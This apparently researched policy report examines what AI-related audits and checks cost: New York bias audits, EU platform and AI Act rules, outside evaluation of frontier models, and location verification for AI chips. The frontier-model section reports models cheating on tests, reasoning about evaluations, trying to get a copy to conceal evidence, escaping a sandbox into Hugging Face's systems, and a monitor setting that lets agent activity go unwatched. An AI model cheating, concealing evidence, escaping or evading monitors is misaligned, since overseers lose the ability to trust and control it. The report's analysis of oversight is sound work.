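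Employers also have reasons besides fines to comply. Some follow the law as a matter of policy, and others may worry about bad publicity or hope that a good audit will impress applicants. Since fines can't explain most of the audits that exist, these other motives probably do.

Employers may also be able to split the fee. The rules let employers that use the same tool rely on one audit of their pooled data, provided that each has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. If 50 customers of a vendor split a $20,000 audit equally, each would pay $400. Beyond the fee, they would still have to prepare the data and show applicants' records to an outsider.

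### Why so few audits appeared

The law's wording best explains the result. An employer can leave the law's scope by giving a tool's score slightly less weight. The wording also makes violators expensive to find. To prove that an employer needed an audit, an investigator must learn how its managers weigh a score against interviews and other evidence, which usually requires access to the company's internal information.

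The regulator's costs therefore result partly from the wording, but the department also neglected checks that would have cost it very little. State auditors found the 17 potential problems by reading documents the department already had, and they tested the hotline with a few phone calls. These failures stem more from priorities and missing expertise than from unavoidable expense.

The audit's price seems to matter least. Very large companies could easily pay it, some employers can share it, and enforcement is so weak that even a steep discount would not make an audit cheaper than the expected fine. Price may still matter to a small employer with a custom-built tool. For many employers, fear of the result could matter more than price, but the law's wording makes it hard to tell how many have decided not to publish for that reason.

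The city could test this explanation with a small change that requires every large employer to state on its website whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if so, why it does or doesn't need an audit. An employer that posted nothing would be breaking the law, and the department could find out without a subpoena. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits centrally in a standard format, which would also make them easier to search.

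Other states have chosen different rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that Connecticut's new law draws on New York's but requires employers to notify people about automated tools rather than audit them. It takes effect in October 2027. If someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider evidence that the employer tested its tool for bias, so a favourable test can help the employer's defence, whereas a New York audit mainly gives the employer's critics material to cite. Illinois also requires notice and bans AI that has a discriminatory effect, but the state has postponed its detailed rules on notices.

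### Yearly audits of very large platforms in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves little doubt about who needs an audit. The European Commission designates "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes their names. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

These audits cover much more than a bias audit does. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining its recommendation systems and assessing the risks its service creates for society. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The company must also publish the audit report. The first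 reports came out in late 2024.

Article 37 doesn't require audit reports to state the auditor's fee. The fee is probably far higher than for a bias audit, but so is the penalty for skipping the audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Even if that company's audit cost €5 million, about a 0.8% chance of the maximum fine would justify the expense. A company that skipped its audit would almost certainly be caught, since the Commission knows which companies owe one.

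The Commission also funds this work by charging the designated companies a yearly supervisory fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, whereas New York's department has to compete for money in the city budget.

The contrast supports the view that price is a poor guide to whether a compulsory audit takes place. The comparison is very rough, though, because the EU is watching a few dozen rich companies, while New York has to watch thousands of employers of all sizes. Audits that do take place may also be unsound, especially since the companies choose and pay their auditors.

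The Commission can find violations without the auditors. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because paid blue check marks misled users about whether an account was genuine. It had opened the investigation behind the fine in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared.

### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats hiring tools as "high-risk" systems but lets providers assess the tools themselves, without requiring an independent audit. Before selling a tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the law's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the system in an EU database. Outside bodies assess only some high-risk systems, including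 certain biometric systems and many medical devices.

Self-assessment saves the provider an auditor's fee and keeps its secrets private, but a careless or dishonest provider can pass the check with a false claim. National authorities can later request the documents and impose fines. How reliably this catches false claims depends on how often they do so, and they could lack staff and expertise, as New York's department did.

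The AI Act's test of who is covered is stricter than New York's in one important way. A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exception is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Many tools that score applicants profile them, and an employer using one can't avoid coverage by giving the score less weight.

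When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, its cost estimates were modest. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's value, with verification accounting for at most about 4%.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the law, published a much higher estimate in 2021 of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, the set of internal procedures that a provider must have. A study for the Commission had estimated that building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The top of that range plus one year of maintenance is about €400,000.

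Both estimates can be right for different companies. A medical-device maker already has a quality management system and may only need to extend it, while a start-up may have none. A company with ten high-risk systems can also spread the expense across them. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that critics were applying its highest figures too widely. All of these numbers are forecasts made before the law was final.

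### Whether cost moved the EU's deadlines

The EU's rules for hiring tools and most other listed high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postponed the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU's hiring rules will start more than four years after New York's.

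Cost arguments were part of the campaign for a delay. In July 2025, leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the law for two years, saying that complex rules were hurting Europe's ability to compete. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed the delay as part of a wider digital package that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

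The Commission's main explanation was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn general requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into things a company can build and test. Several countries had also not yet set up authorities to supervise the law. The Commission argued that these delays made compliance more burdensome than it had expected.

The effects of late standards and of cost are hard to separate. Without a standard, a provider has to guess what will satisfy the authorities, and may pay lawyers and engineers for work it later has to repeat. But the complaint was about the cost of complying with the whole law, most of which comes from building and documenting systems rather than checking them. The late standards would have been a problem even if the assessments had been free. Cost arguments probably helped make a delay politically acceptable, but there is little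 sign that the price of the conformity assessment itself changed the date.

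## Case reports on outside evaluation of the most capable models

Outsiders examine the most capable AI models mostly by private agreement with the developers, although an Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large developers to commission a yearly audit. A thorough examination takes weeks of work by specialists whom few organisations employ. In late 2026, two leading developers agreed to far more of this work than before, even though it had not become cheaper.

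### What an evaluation consumes

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). OpenAI also explained how to run the model as a coding agent and answered a questionnaire about risks.

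METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, shared by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

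To fix this, METR needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on, not more computing. Such tasks are expensive because people have to do them first, and this cost grows as models improve. For an earlier set of 189 tasks, *HCAST* (Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is more than $150,000. A set of just 20 tasks of 100 hours each, with three people trying each task, would take 6,000 hours and cost $600,000.

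Running the models can cost much less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. But the cost varies widely between models. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o, partly because o1 reasons at length before it answers and produced about eight times as many tokens.

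An evaluator can save money by giving the model less time or simpler tools, but may then underestimate what it can do. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5's measured performance on cyberattack exercises changed materially with the harness, the software through which a model uses tools.

Evaluators also take up the time of the developer's staff. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR used unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

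### What evaluators have to spend

METR's income has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a project with the research institute RAND, of which METR would receive about $17 million. A year later, METR (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, nearly five times the combined $15 million, though the commitments may cover several years.

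Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in public funding in 2025, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

These totals don't show what an evaluation costs, because the money also pays for basic research, new tests and incident investigations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that companies have provided access and tokens, but doesn't put a value on them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists staff vetting, company laptops, supervised workspaces, and the time of engineers, lawyers and managers as expenses for the developer, but gives no amounts. A useful estimate would need the hours worked by both the evaluator and the developer, and the market price of the tokens.

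### How developers have rationed testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for o3. GPT-4 testers had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

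Developers can give outside assessors more time by letting them start on an unfinished model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. But an early checkpoint can behave differently from the released model.

Developers have also changed the testing schedules in their safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full evaluation at least every three months during a model's development. The 2024 version extended this to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for evaluations whenever a model's effective compute doubled. In 2025, OpenAI moved to automated tests that it could run often, with slower "deep dives" by experts to check them. It said a rule tied to compute was less suitable now that it could improve models more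 frequently and without large new training runs.

A developer can also rely on an evaluation of a different model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves a lot of work and makes sense for dangers that depend on ability, such as weapons design. But a less capable model may deceive more often, so Anthropic also checked Opus 5 for new signs of misalignment.

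These decisions suggest that time was scarcer than money. Suppose a $500,000 evaluation delays by two weeks the release of a model that would earn $5 million a day. The delay puts off $70 million of revenue, 140 times the evaluator's fee. Much of that revenue would still arrive later, but some customers might choose a rival in the meantime. Halving the delay would therefore help the developer far more than halving the fee. Automation and testing that begins long before release appeal to developers mainly because they shorten the delay.

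### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model can also miss the most serious problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that dangerous behaviour may begin while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on how the company monitors it. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, says that testing the finished model could not have caught this.

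Embedded assessments put evaluators inside the company instead. In the first, according to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. An outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this flaw.

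After the Hugging Face incident, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

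Anthropic was the first to begin outside evaluation. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR sees the unpublished information and publishes its conclusions. Syzov (2026), covering the announcement for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

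OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involves four organisations, each with a narrower task. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

| Evaluator and host | Scale | Access | Main restriction |
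|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can remove a few agreed types of information from reports |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
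| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments, one agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
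| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' inner workings | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what OpenAI refused and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public won't see the results on internal-only models, which is a serious gap because such models caused the Hugging Face incident.

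NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule protects secrets but could discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

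Even limited publication rights may improve on earlier practice. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Who pays and what that shows about a threshold

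METR accepts no payment for its assessments, so donors fund most of the work. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI will provide computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also supplies the tools and computing for Apollo's tests. The terms Mowshowitz quotes list no fee for Apollo or Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

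Anthropic pays one of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

Suppose each evaluator costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads. METR's six people at Anthropic would then cost $2.4 million a year, and Apollo's six at OpenAI would cost $800,000 for four months. If Anthropic's staff spent an hour on the assessment for every hour that METR spent, the total cost of the METR assessment might double to about $5 million a year. That is 5% of a $100 million training run, which is within the range that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues thought developers might accept for proofs of training. It would be a smaller share of a large developer's yearly training costs, because such a developer trains more than one model a year.

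The amount of checking rose much more than its cost could have fallen. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took three person-weeks, while six people working full time for a year would provide about 300. Incentives had also changed. The Hugging Face incident had frightened the public, and OpenAI said the incident had slowed model development and caused expensive delays to research. Companies had also pledged to work with independent evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the inspection game, these changes made catching a problem more valuable, so checks were worthwhile at a higher cost.

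This is some of the clearest evidence that a cost threshold can move, but it doesn't show where the threshold is, because a company that accepts free evaluators has not revealed what it would pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to work with METR, but on quite different terms, and price is unlikely to be the reason for the difference. The restrictions mostly concern conversations, internal models and confidential data, so exposure and the consequences of the findings seem to matter more than the expense of the work. However, OpenAI's programme is a pilot and may grow.

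Money and staff more plausibly limit the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect assessments to burden evaluators more than developers, because so few organisations are qualified. A staff member who spends four months inside one company can't test another company's model during that time.

Gyges, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to oversee Anthropic, which can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. After Gyges wrote in September, Anthropic gave up its veto. This answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues point out that a voluntary scheme also exposes the companies that take part to bad publicity and lawsuits,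 while those that refuse face less risk.

### What automation makes cheaper

AI systems can now do some of the evaluators' work. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the users and tools that another model encounters, and a third scores the transcripts. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and the program turns it into a long conversation. Anthropic tried 111 such descriptions on 14 models, a task that would have taken a very long time by hand.

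Automated investigators are weaker when they don't know what to look for. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single agent found the underlying cause in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, still less than half, and took correspondingly more computing.

Automated tests also let customers compare AI agents directly. A testing company could put every leading agent through the same scenarios and publish how often each one cheats. Developers wouldn't have to open their offices or reveal any secrets.

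Low prices help evaluators most in finding common faults. By the sampling formula, an evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. At $1.84 a run, that costs about $550. For the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the evaluator would need about 300,000 runs, at a cost of about $550,000. If a company's agents run millions of times a day, that rarer fault would occur dozens of times daily.

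More runs may not help at all if the model behaves differently during tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that such behaviour was obvious enough to detect. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because the model might have learned to hide it. A low cheating rate in a public comparison would be ambiguous for the same reason. To interpret it, evaluators need to know how the developer trained the model and how the model behaves in ordinary use, which only the developer can tell them. Cryptographic proofs might one day confirm parts of the training without revealing secrets, but they can't show whether staff respond to warnings.

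Automation thus makes the easier checks cheaper but does not replace the expensive ones. It can still free experts for the harder work, provided somebody verifies the automated evaluators' reports. This verification can be difficult when experts have more transcripts than they can read, as in the six-day investigation at OpenAI.

### Public inspectors or a private market

Stein and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes and treat the cost of verification as one part of a regime's "criticality", together with the sensitivity of the information, the uncertainty of the risks and the possible harm to outsiders. Where criticality is high, as in aviation, public bodies tend to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under public supervision. Public bodies also tend to be more involved in markets with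 a few large firms.

Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could audit a company's management and security, and run tests that require only sending the model questions.

However, they use an unusual measure of verification cost, scoring an audit by how invasive it is rather than by how much anyone spends on it. Their comparison is therefore a better guide to how much audits expose than to how much money they take. Reading a company's internal messages, for example, can be cheap but very invasive, while paying people to complete hundreds of hours of test tasks can be expensive but barely invasive.

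A stronger objection is that a common practice may not work well. Stein and colleagues describe who carries out audits but don't measure how effective the audits are. They assume that a regime works well when the auditor suits the conditions in the industry. They also estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees. At an assumed $250,000 each, 300 people would cost $75 million a year, more than seven times what Congress allowed for the American institute in 2024. Stein and colleagues call their staffing estimates rough and suggest funding the work with a mix of public money and industry fees.

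*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for a larger private role in governing AI, because insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence can give companies a financial reason to reduce risk. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to know how likely they are, and a bank that buys an AI system wants to know whether it is safe. Either might demand an audit, and competing auditors might find cheaper ways to do it. These incentives would work best for harm that falls on the insurer or customer. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one.

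The main problem with private auditors is that the company they examine usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whose work Stein and colleagues cite, tested a remedy in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

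Developers could pay fees into a similar fund for AI evaluation, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of auditors from which firms would receive audits suited to their expertise. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where many firms could take a pollution reading. Few organisations can examine the monitoring of a leading AI company, and each company may want to approve the people who see its secrets, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff.

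## The dispute over checking where AI chips are

Finding out roughly where an AI chip is takes far less work than evaluating a leading AI model. It requires only a short message and a clock, and published estimates imply a cost of a few dollars per chip per year. Yet American law does not require these location checks, 19 months after Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025.

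The Act responds to smuggling. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China this way in three months.

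CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts' estimates that more than a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It also says that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Tracking Nvidia's exports would not have helped with those chips, because Huawei designed them.

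Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Whether smuggling happens is therefore no longer in dispute, but how to check for it still is.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

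Ping-based location verification relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

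300 × *t*/2 km

from the server. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The server has ruled out Shenzhen without learning the chip's exact position. In practice the limit is tighter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

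A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. If the same chip took 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be up to 6,000 km away. That radius includes Beijing, but the delay might just come from a congested network in Malaysia. The verifier would have to try again from a closer server or use another method.

The check is also harder near China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a chip's reply in under a millisecond to rule out the chip being in China. That leaves almost no time for the chip to sign anything. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but only if it was sure that nobody could make a chip sign faster.

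Satellite positioning would be less useful than pings, according to Transformer, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. A ping gives the server only the chip's identity and rough distance, not the data the chip is processing. Researchers have already demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

### What a ping can miss

The method is sound for the claim "this chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore" as long as the key stays in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the pings while the chip was used in China. Extracting a key from one chip may be difficult and slow, but a state could consider the effort worthwhile if the same technique worked on 10,000 chips.

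A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the server. The exporter may suspect a problem when the pings stop, but the chip keeps working, and the shell company may have vanished by then. Pings are therefore more useful for stopping the next shipment than for recovering smuggled chips. If a distributor diverts 500 chips a month, it could divert 6,000 before an annual audit detected it, whereas daily pings would give the exporter reason to stop supplying it after the first 500.

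Even a perfect location check can't identify who is using a chip. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Those chips would pass every location check, so catching that kind of use would require customer records or checks on what the chips compute.

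### Audits and attestations

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several "chip security mechanisms", including pings, on-site audits, and company attestations (signed statements that all the chips are accounted for).

| Mechanism | Main expense | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | An inspector's time and travel | The chips are at the site on the day of the visit | With enough notice, an owner can bring missing chips back or borrow others |
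| Company attestation | Record-keeping | A company that regulators can punish says that it still controls the chips | A false statement passes unless somebody investigates |
| Ping | Software and landmark servers | The chip's key is within a certain distance | It fails if someone copies the key, and a slow reply proves little |

Audits cost less per chip at larger sites. If a visit costs $20,000 (an assumed figure), that is $2 per chip in a data centre with 10,000 chips, but $400 per chip at a site with 50. Small resellers, where smuggling is probably easier, would be the most expensive to cover per chip. At a large site, the inspector can save time by checking a random sample of serial numbers.

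The timing of the visit matters more than the size of the sample. Rehman points out that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, so an inspector might announce the date in advance. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites. Surprise visits need not cost much more than scheduled ones, so this weakness comes from the Act's design rather than from the cost of inspection.

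Attestations are probably the cheapest option, because a well-run company already tracks equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars apiece. They are also the easiest to falsify. To address this, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed only an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary to sign, and only if it kept continuous control of the chips. American courts can reach such a company's assets and executives, but not those of a shell company in a third country. A 2026 version would also accept other entities that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable.

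### The price of a ping network

Transformer reports IAPS's estimates of the two main costs. Updating the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them, might cost less than $1 million. The landmark network would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

The servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year if the expense were spread over a million exported chips, or $25 to $125 if it were spread over 100,000. Even the highest figure is about 0.4% of the price of a $30,000 chip. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud, so a verifier might not need to build its own network.

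These are forecasts by a think tank, and they leave out the cost of protecting the system against attackers, helping customers whose chips fail to respond, and dealing with countries that restrict the export of data. Still, the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before pings added several per cent to the price of a chip.

Set-up time is also disputed. Some critics say that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while IAPS thought a systematic roll-out could take as little as six months. James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, that much of the technology was already there.

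Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet owns the chips and would bear the loss if they were stolen, so it both pays for the check and benefits from it. Nvidia, by contrast, has already been paid for the chips it would track.

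### What the official estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) is the official estimate of the bill's cost to the government. The office published it on 1 May, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March. The office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

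Those ten people would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The estimate leaves out what Nvidia and other exporters would spend on building pings, arranging audits or collecting attestations, although that expense is what the industry and the bill's supporters disagree about.

The omission follows from how a federal law defines "mandates". That law requires the office to say whether a bill would impose large costs on private companies. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, which BIS has no obligation to grant. The law therefore treats a new licence condition as part of seeking permission rather than as a mandate, however much it costs to meet.

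The office did find one private-sector mandate, which would require companies that make, sell or transfer the chips without needing a licence to give BIS information on request. It expected them to have this information already, so it put the cost below the legal threshold of $214 million a year. The office did not estimate what location verification would cost the industry. That cost may well be below $214 million too, but a reader who sees only the summary line, "Yes, Under Threshold", could easily think the office had found this.

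The office also expects BIS to refuse more export licences if the bill passes. A refused licence can lose a chipmaker a sale, and the cost of that result could easily exceed the expense of the check itself.

### How many checks the regulator can run

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2024 financial year, which also paid for its work on aircraft parts, chemicals, machine tools and everything else it controls. It had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. In 2023, it carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks, only some of which concerned chips. In these checks, officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as declared.

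If BIS set aside a tenth of its checks, or 150 a year, for AI chips and chose at random among 1,000 foreign sites, each site would have a 15% chance of a visit in a given year. A shell company set up to last three months would have about a 4% chance. The ten extra staff in the official estimate would barely change these odds, because most of their listed duties are office work.

Pings would help a great deal, because servers could contact every connected chip daily without sending anyone abroad. But each failed ping creates work. If servers pinged a million chips daily and one in 10,000 failed to answer for an innocent reason, such as a repair or a network fault, there would be 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. That is about 24 times the number of end-use checks BIS carried out in 2023. BIS would need exporters to resolve most of these alarms before they reached it. The 2026 version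 of the bill allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they have any duty to report a failure.

### Industry's objections

In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the trade group TechNet called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and said they could come "at too great a cost" without achieving their goals. The groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The SIA gave its verdict of "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

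Foster gives a quite different account of private talks with Nvidia, an SIA member. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, he said Nvidia's representatives answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. Foster also has an interest in showing that the bill would work, because he co-sponsored it.

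The two statements could both be true. Nvidia could probably build a ping that works for honest customers, while the SIA may have meant a system that could withstand a hostile government. But the bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, and audits and attestations have already been used and tested.

The objection about trust is harder to dismiss. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will see any tracking feature as a step towards a backdoor (a hidden way into the chip) or a kill switch (a way to disable it remotely). Chinese authorities raised security questions about Nvidia's chips in 2025, and the company replied publicly that they had no backdoors or kill switches. If buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia stopped believing this, some might buy Huawei's less capable chips instead, which would reduce American influence over where AI chips go.

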